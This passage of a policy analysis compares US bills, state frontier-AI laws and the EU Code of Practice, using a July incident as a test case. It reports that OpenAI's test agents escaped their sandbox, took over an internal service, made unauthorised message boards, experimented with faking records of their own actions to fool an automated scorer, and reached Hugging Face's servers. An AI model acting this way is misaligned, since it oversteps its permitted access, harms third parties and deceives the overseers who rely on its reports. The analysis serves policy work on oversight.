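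The testing exclusion may not cover what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers. The House text defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Homeland Security could argue that the agents left that environment when they escaped from the sandbox. But the sponsors did not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the test was still running and that the agents were still trying to pass it.

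It may matter less that the model was unreleased. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest on a more capable pre-release model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The revenue and service requirements determine which companies are covered, while the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of computing. Once OpenAI qualified through its commercial products, the department could claim authority over the company's internal models too. The department could also settle the point by rule, because it would have to update both definitions every year. The bill does not give it the same power over the definition of a covered incident, which contains the testing exclusion.

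There is a good reason to exclude tests. Researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If every success led to a government report and perhaps a shutdown order, companies would run fewer of these experiments. The sponsors could protect this research by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment, so that an escape would count.

Even with that change, the bill would have worked slowly. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July, so the company's report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. By then, the company had already reported that the model family was shut down.

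The bill also fits poorly with the sponsors' other example, the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order followed a test by Amazon's researchers, and nobody had reported any deaths or large losses. Under the bill, Homeland Security could have required Anthropic to keep the ability to suspend suspicious accounts, but it would have struggled to justify an emergency order.

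Gottheimer's review would probably have missed the breach. The NSA would never have received the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. The agency would have seen GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but it would have been looking for skill at cyberattack. OpenAI already knew about that skill and was measuring it, but had not expected the agents' choice of targets. The NSA might have learned something indirectly, because developers would have to disclose their safety tests. An examiner who read about the unauthorised message board in May could have asked about it before the company's next release.

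The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering the breach because it applies to internal use and counts "loss of control" as an incident, with no exception for tests. It has a narrower exception for a model that deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI could not easily have relied on it because ExploitGym tested hacking skills.

The sponsors do not define loss of control, and this is the weak point. The breach may not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's strict definition, and a company that did not want to report could use that definition until the under secretary issued guidance.

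The start of the 72 hours would have mattered even more, and it would have depended on how OpenAI's responders classified the event. If they had recognised the agents' takeover of an internal service on 5 July as a loss of control, a report would have been due on 8 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face. They treated it as an ordinary security fault, which the act would not require them to report. If OpenAI first had reason to believe it had lost control on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, after the damage.

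An assessor with regular access to the company might have questioned that classification. However, the under secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If the rules took the full 180 days, the hiring deadline would fall at least a year and a half after enactment. An emergency order would also have been unlikely, because officials would have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

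Other bills would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed one, and Trahan has a similar bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under such a law, Hugging Face could seek damages without anyone having to decide whether the event was a safety failure or a cyberattack.

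### The proposed containment amendment

After the breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to strengthen the bill. In August he pushed to add language on containment and to hold a September markup, the committee session where members amend a bill and vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

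His amendment addresses an omission. The act would require developers to plan for securing their weights against unauthorised transfer and to report a loss of control, but it would not specifically require them to keep a dangerous test inside its sandbox. The under secretary could perhaps add that duty through the minimum requirements for risk plans, but a later official would find it harder to drop if it were written into the statute.

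To cover a breach like the one in July, the duty would have to apply to internal tests of models that a company does not plan to release. It would also need a standard that somebody checks before the test begins. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and thought it secure, so a law that simply required it to contain the agents would not have kept them in, though prosecutors could have pursued the violation afterwards. A better rule might also require staff to stop a test after the first unexplained escape until they understood why the agents had tried to get out. That rule would have applied after the first unauthorised message board in May, and again on 5 July.

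The amendment would not fix the gaps in the other two bills. Homeland Security would still face the testing exclusion, and the NSA would still see only models on their way to release. It is also unclear whether the idea is still under consideration. According to a summary by Lau and colleagues, the changes Trahan was considering in November would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The summary does not mention containment.

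In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST write standards for several catastrophic risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The standards would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. Her proposal is a framework and not yet a bill, but it would let one civilian agency deal with both espionage and agents that escape testing.

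### A safety case made from security precedents

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline from November, proposes a similar scope but argues for it differently. It argues from national security, comparing AI with nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems, and recommends a safety regime like those governments built for them. It proposes the rule "the more dangerous the AI, the stronger the safeguards".

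First, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together create a hazard scale within six months, defining levels of danger and the safeguards for each. The outline bases the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

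A team of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as examiners do at banks and nuclear facilities. They would have full access and review the safeguards while the company was still building a model. The outline gives a military example, in which the Pentagon stations staff inside weapons factories instead of waiting for a weapon to misfire.

The third part covers AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use on high-risk missions. Contractors would have to assess risks, allow independent tests and disclose serious incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face penalties and lawsuits. According to the outline, legal protections designed for makers of conventional weapons might otherwise shield AI companies from liability even for failures they should have foreseen.

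Of these proposals, embedding examiners would have had the best chance of catching the July breach. The examiners would have been on site in May, June and early July, with authority to ask why agents kept appearing where they did not belong.

The nuclear comparison has limits. A nuclear facility's hazard category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. Nobody can measure a model's tendency to escape control as reliably, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The agencies could probably define levels for weapons and cyber skills within six months, but a good scale for loss of control may take longer.

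The outline's section on consequences, titled "weapons-grade accountability", is also less specific than that title implies. It describes penalties for defence contractors, but not what an examiner could do about a commercial model that failed an inspection. The outline may still be more politically persuasive than the bills, because a legislator who distrusts talk of superintelligence can support it as an extension of rules for plutonium and anthrax. It also promises that examiners would stay out of "content moderation", the subject that had made JD Vance hostile to safety regulation.

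### Prospects in the new Congress

Besides their House majority, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need 290 votes in the House, up to 31 more than they will have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they will have.

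President Trump may well use his veto. In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. He also said that existing laws were enough, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign new rules (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

The Senate's Republican leaders were less dismissive. John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test developers' products. The negotiators had not settled how the government could stop unsafe models, but one option would let companies challenge a decision to block a model in federal court.

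Seven of the 26 founding members of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus are Republicans. Its founding statement lists "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security" in one sentence, as quoted in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, co-chairs the caucus, which treats safety and security as a single subject.

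Committee politics may also affect which agency is put in charge. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees, the American AI Security Act to the energy and intelligence committees, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the homeland security committee. Each chair would gain influence if an agency the committee oversees took charge. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming chairs were already lobbying against a single select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

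But senators don't always favour the agencies their committees oversee. Mark Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, yet he would have NIST lead model testing, according to Crowell & Moring.

Lieu has the most immediate plan, which is to get the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January. If that fails, he will be better placed to promote it in the new one, because on 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He and Trahan will have to agree on how the bills fit together. If Congress passed both in their July form, the AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a power to shut down models, while the FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's power exclusive in cases of imminent catastrophic risk.

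### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors disagree most about the states' role. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names three existing state laws as targets, from California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

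Supporters of this approach want a single set of rules. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, warned in June that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put American companies behind China. She was defending the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. Her concern is reasonable for incident reports, since a company handling an emergency should not have to fill in dozens of different forms.

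Opponents want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others argued that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI, 2026). They also wanted the government to write binding standards itself and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss of control in unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act would only partly meet the demand for government-written standards, because the government would set minimum requirements but each company would write its own plan.

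Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gives them 24. If federal law is a ceiling, it overrides the state rule and developers have 72 hours everywhere. If it is a floor, the 24-hour rule still applies in that state, but the federal deadline overrides any state rule that allows a week.

Trahan has moved towards a federal floor. On 19 November she published a new summary of the bill, which would now keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill, also with a floor, on testing, audits and disclosure. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him. That would probably please most of her party, but she would lose the bill's lead Republican, and she needs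 Republican votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature.

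## State laws and the EU code that cover safety and security together

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which Congress may override. Each law covers misuse, loss of control and the theft of weights together. The European Union takes much the same approach in its binding AI Act and a voluntary code for developers, which has a chapter titled "Safety and Security". Because these texts list particular harms and duties, their drafters didn't have to decide whether frontier AI is a safety problem or a security problem.

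### California's two definitions

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

"Catastrophic risk" means much the same as in the federal FRONTIER Act, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of control. Help with a weapon is misuse, and evading control is loss of control. An unsupervised cyberattack could be either, since a criminal may have launched the agent or the model may have started the attack on its own.

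The other definition, "critical safety incident", determines what a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers four kinds of event:

| Event | Condition for reporting it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
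| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm results |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it |

Theft and loss of control therefore appear under one heading, with the same condition. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

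The injury condition removes most thefts from the list, because a spy who copies weights rarely hurts anyone in the act. If a foreign intelligence service took a model in March and the developer found out in April, the developer would not have to report it as a theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. By then, it may be impossible to connect the injury with the stolen copy. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, explained in the AI Safety Newsletter article *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that governments need to hear about harms from weight access or loss of control so that they can "intervene before they escalate". Requiring an injury before a report gives governments less time to intervene.

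The list is so narrow that at most one item would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was injured, so OpenAI would not have had to report it as a theft or a loss of control. The item on deception might have applied, because some agents had experimented with faking records of their own actions. But OpenAI could have argued that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer rather than subvert the company's monitoring. The state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

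A separate chapter of SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers, defines an incident more broadly. Under that definition, a theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss. The definition does not widen the developer's duty to report, because it only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents.

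### What California dropped after the veto

A year earlier, state senator Scott Wiener had proposed a much stricter bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have given developers 72 hours to report the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The foreign intelligence service in the example would probably have triggered a report in April.

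SB 1047 also specified a type of adversary. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against unauthorised access and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who use cyber, physical and deceptive methods. That definition fits the intelligence services of large states fairly well. The corresponding duty in SB 53 is to publish a description of how the company secures unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", and the developer decides which parties to guard against.

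Wiener also dropped several other duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. For a violation that caused death, damage or theft, or that imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power had cost $500 million, the first penalty could have reached $50 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

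Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people would use them, not that it combined safety with security. In his veto message, quoted in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security.

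He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. After they published their final report in June 2025, Wiener amended SB 53, which he had introduced that January, to include their findings. The amended bill required "safety and security protocols", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly committee reports that legislators made several changes during 2025 to satisfy opponents. They renamed the protocols "frontier AI frameworks", lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, and removed a requirement for independent audits. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's earlier analysis.

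Dropping "security" from the name of the protocols changed very little, because developers must still describe how they secure their weights. The new condition about harm had a much larger effect, although it left the vocabulary unchanged.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version required "safety and security protocols" and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It would also have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable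 risk of critical harm, according to MultiState.

The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word and lowers the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The main difference is that New York sets a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours from when a developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. MultiState compares this with the deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since the law creates its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can also make rules. It could therefore later specify in more detail what an adequate description of weight security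 contains.

New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to a theft that injures nobody, because the state also copied California's condition that someone be physically hurt. Legislators took the deadline from cybersecurity law but not the rule for which incidents must be reported. A bank generally has to report a serious intrusion even if nobody was physically hurt.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which began as SB 315, has the same condition. Developers there also have 72 hours to report, and they must notify both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

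The Illinois law goes further in one respect, because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. A developer's framework must cover both its tests for catastrophic risk and the security of its weights, so an auditor will presumably need expertise in both biological testing and network security.

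Lawyers disagree about how much of the audit the public will see. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to a "high-level summary", whereas the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a redacted copy of the report. A developer can leave an awkward finding out of a summary without readers knowing, while redactions at least show them where something is missing.

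*Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, classifies the law as a "cybersecurity regulation" and lists its concern as "safety", and both labels are defensible.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, so developers are legally bound to protect the weights.

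These duties are brief, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. The independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting of its third chapter, on safety and security, describe it as one way of complying with the Act. According to the European Commission (2025), developers can rely on that chapter to meet their duties on systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

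According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). This list is much wider than California's and can cover the effects on people's rights that the British government removed from its institute's work. However, developers must give the four named risks particular attention.

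For each risk, the developer estimates how likely and how severe it is and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds protections and repeats the assessment. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) divides the protections into two commitments. The safety measures concern what the model does and who can use it. They include filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving vetted users access before everyone else. The security measures concern the weights and include encryption, a register of every device that holds a copy, limits on how fast data can leave, background checks on staff, and outside security reviews.

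Each developer must define a "security goal" that names the adversaries its defences should withstand. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect given what its models can do. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The drafters didn't name foreign intelligence services, although SB 1047 in effect did, but a company whose model could help build a weapon would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect their interest.

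The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents and information, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion.

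The power to demand information may be the most useful for security, because outsiders can test a model's refusals but cannot see how its weights are stored. The Commission can ask a company that signed the Code how its defences meet the security goal it has already written down, while a company that didn't sign has to justify its defences in some other way.

| | California's SB 53, with New York's differences | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
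|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10^25 operations in training, or a decision by the Commission |
| What it regulates | Published plans, model reports and incident reports, including the security of weights | Assessment of risks, safety measures, security measures and incident reports |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services also makes rules in New York | The European Commission |
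| What is public | Plans and model reports with redactions; yearly anonymised totals of incidents | Summaries, where publication helps to assess or reduce a risk |
| What happens on a breach | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for a repeat in New York | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million; possible withdrawal of the model |

### Security in the service of safety

The *Safety and Security Chapter* treats security mostly as a condition of safety. Developers must secure their models well enough to keep the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable. They are exempt from this commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense only if the commitment is meant to protect the public rather than the developer's property, since a thief who steals the weaker model gains no dangerous capabilities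 that were not already publicly available.

The exemption could apply to an ageing model fairly soon, since open models trail the leading closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months, though the lag may differ for other skills. Under the Code, a signatory might eventually be able to relax the protection of a model it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training. The AI Act's own duty of adequate cybersecurity contains no such exemption.

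The drafters also connected the two lists in smaller ways. Safety measures have to hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking attempts, which is how a security specialist would test them. The security measures against insiders also apply to the model itself, which might copy its own weights out or commit sabotage. One of those measures is to run models in sandboxes, so the Code treats the containment that failed at OpenAI as a security measure against a loss of control.

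SB 53 connects safety and security more loosely. It lists the security of model weights as one of ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, but it does not require stronger security for more dangerous models. The Assembly committee explains that the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to disclose what they do.

A developer can nevertheless break the law by failing to follow its own framework. This turns promises like those in Anthropic's scaling policy into legal duties for as long as the company keeps them in its framework. It also gives companies a reason to make their promises vague, because a promise to keep out organised criminals gives the attorney general something definite to enforce, while a promise of "appropriate" security does not. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but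 no official can reject the change.

### Publishing a report without helping an attacker

Safety and security duties conflict most directly over publication. Suppose a developer finds that its filter for dangerous biology questions fails when a user splits a request into several harmless-looking parts. Outside scientists need to know this to judge the developer's safety claims. But the same information could help someone plan an attack or try the trick on a rival's model.

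Under SB 53, a developer can remove information from a published document if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the original for five years. New York's rule is almost identical. In the biology example, the company could presumably disclose that its filter has a weakness and how often the filter fails, but withhold the method.

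SB 1047 would have let companies redact information only for public safety, trade secrets or legal confidentiality. The attorney general could have seen the unredacted protocol and audit report on request. SB 53 added cybersecurity and national security to the permitted reasons and dropped the attorney general's right of access, though a court could presumably still order a company to produce the originals in a lawsuit. SB 53 also imposes weaker security duties than SB 1047 would have.

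Putting trade secrets in the same clause as public safety is also awkward, because a company may have an honest reason to hide how its filter works and a purely commercial reason to hide how badly the filter performed. The required explanation should separate the two, but the company writes it. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that published four reassuring results and removed a fifth might break that rule, though it could raise the defence that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

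California and New York exempt incident reports entirely from public-records requests. California's legislators wrote in the act that the information could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". This is a good reason during an emergency, but a weaker one a year later, when the developer has repaired the fault and other companies could learn from it. By then the public will have only anonymised totals, which California is due to publish from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may learn very little from a total unless they can guess whose incident it was. Illinois will also publish totals, after removing information that could compromise security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

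The EU code gives the regulator more information than the public. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter*, the Commission's AI Office receives a developer's framework and its report on each model, without redactions unless national-security law requires them. A regulator with competent staff can therefore check the biology filter properly. The developer publishes only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk. These leave out details that would undermine the protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public may therefore learn less than in California, where developers must publish the whole framework except for redactions.

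Secrecy also makes outside testing harder. Each external evaluator with deep access to a model could leak its weights or be tricked into revealing a password. These texts don't resolve this conflict, but they allow a developer to protect a model and still have it tested externally, because the security duties apply to unauthorised access and a developer can authorise a tester.

### Whether to keep the terms apart

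One practical argument for regulating safety and security separately is that they require different expertise. A specialist in network defence may be unable to tell whether a test of a model's honesty is meaningful, and a researcher who studies models' goals may have no experience catching spies. The work also moves at different speeds. Investigators need to act within hours of a theft, whereas finding out why a model misbehaved can take months of research into its training. If one grade covered both, a developer might also use its good security record to distract from poor safety testing.

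The history of SB 53 supports the argument. It makes some sense to require developers to report a loss of control only when it causes an injury, because the term is vague and they might otherwise have to report every agent that misread its instructions. But the same condition works poorly for theft of model weights, because theft is easy to define and the harm usually comes later, from someone the developer cannot see. A drafter who treated the two events separately would have been more likely to notice that they need different conditions.

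A law can provide for different experts without having separate regulators. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board with one seat each for an expert in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and weapons. The European Code keeps its safety and security commitments separate but makes a single regulator responsible for both.

Supporters of a combined approach can also reply that severe incidents tend to involve both safety and security, and that nobody knows on the first day which kind of problem came first. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal service on 5 July, the company's responders treated it as a security fault, which the FRONTIER Act would not have required them to report. If safety and security incidents had separate regulators, a company would have to work out the cause before it knew whom to tell, and it might choose whichever explanation suited it.

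The Code largely avoids this problem by basing reporting deadlines on what happened rather than why. A first report is due within two days of a model seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and fifteen days of other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches explicitly include the copying of weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself, and a breach counts even if it causes no injury.

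Under those deadlines, calling the 5 July takeover a security fault could have required OpenAI to report it instead of excusing the company from reporting. If the breach was serious enough, the report would have been due by 10 July, ten days before OpenAI learned about Hugging Face. Coverage is the weak point, because the AI Act's duties apply to developers of models on the European market, and most of the activity in July came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, whether or not they plan to sell them.

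## The arguments for and against a security framing

California's legislators and the drafters of the European code covered theft, misuse and loss of control without choosing between safety and security. Some people who want stronger rules prefer a security framing, which presents frontier AI mainly as a threat from adversaries, because they expect it to win more support and make use of existing agencies. Critics expect it to bring secrecy, a fear of falling behind rivals, and neglect of unintended harms.

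### A job the state already has

Few people dispute that a government should protect its population from attack. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon or hack a power company, supporters of a security framing only need to argue that this duty covers attacks made with AI.

In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, uses this reasoning to argue for limiting regulation. He would reserve most new AI law for "capability leaps", meaning harms that used to be impossible or within reach of only a few well-resourced groups. A pathogen designed by someone with little scientific training would qualify, but a more convincing deepfake would not, because existing law on deception can handle it with modest changes. Scheduling software, tutoring programs and other "boring AI"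 would stay under ordinary consumer and discrimination law, which would spare small companies that can't afford compliance departments.

Frazier uses privacy to test his distinction between new problems and old ones made worse. A model can infer pregnancy or depression from data that a person shared for some other reason, and rules based on consent don't prevent this. He considers this a new problem but accepts that reasonable people may disagree. Bias is a clearer case, because unfair decisions about welfare are an old wrong. Under his approach they would get little new AI law, however many people a model treated unfairly.

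Governments' duty to protect people from attack doesn't by itself favour a security framing over a safety one, since they also license drugs, certify aircraft and inspect reactors without citing a threat of attack. That duty does seem to have mattered to the Trump administration, which had dismissed talk of safety but arranged early access to new models once the danger was a cyberattack.

### Whether "security" wins more support

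Frazier also thinks legislation is easier to pass if it is framed around security, because members of both parties support national security. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, gives some reason to doubt this. On 10 and 11 June 2026, pollsters asked 1,007 likely American voters eight questions about federal oversight of advanced models.

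| Option that favours oversight | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, rather than no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| A focus on safety review, rather than on AI opportunity | 69% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
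| Required review, rather than voluntary | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led standards, rather than company-led | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |

Testing for national-security risks came last. It did no better than a formal safety review among Republicans (65% versus 66%) and worse among Democrats (56% versus 64%). Chance could account for much of the difference, though, because these groups are small. The margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about 7 points for the roughly 340 Republicans.

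The questions also differed in more than their labels. The national-security question described tests that the government was already arranging with AI companies. Since 94% of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of the president, they may have objected to his administration doing the testing rather than to the security label. Each question also mixed safety and security language. In the full wording published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the national-security question ended with a reference to "government safety testing", while the question that offered a choice between safety review and AI opportunity listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as examples of the risks.

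The institute says that for several topics it used split samples, in which different respondents see different wordings. But the toplines list no separate sample sizes for these eight questions, although they do for others that only some respondents answered. If everyone answered all eight, the earlier questions may have influenced the later answers.

Other items in the poll don't show that a security framing lowers support. Cybersecurity requirements to keep foreign governments away from American models were favoured by 70% of respondents. Support was highest on control, with 84% agreeing that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI and 86% wanting a guaranteed "off switch". However, respondents were asked to agree or disagree with those two statements without seeing a counterargument, so the results can't be fairly compared directly with the rest.

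Republican voters don't seem to object to either "safety" or "security". In a May poll of Republican voters by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 71% wanted the law to require independent "security testing" of the most advanced systems. The same share preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise that "things stay safe" to David Sacks's call to "let the private sector cook", which 12% chose.

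Democrats and Republicans agree less when a question involves other countries. A poll by Fox News (2026), which doesn't campaign on AI, found that about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

A proper test would give two random groups the same proposal, labelled a safety review for one and a security review for the other. No well-known study of frontier AI appears to have done this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer than the American polls. In its conjoint experiment, people in seven countries chose between regulatory schemes whose features varied at random, which made it possible to estimate the effect of each feature separately. Respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. But the alternative to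 safety was innovation, so the result doesn't show how people would have responded to "security".

Support also matters less when voters care more about other things. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in finding out what worked.

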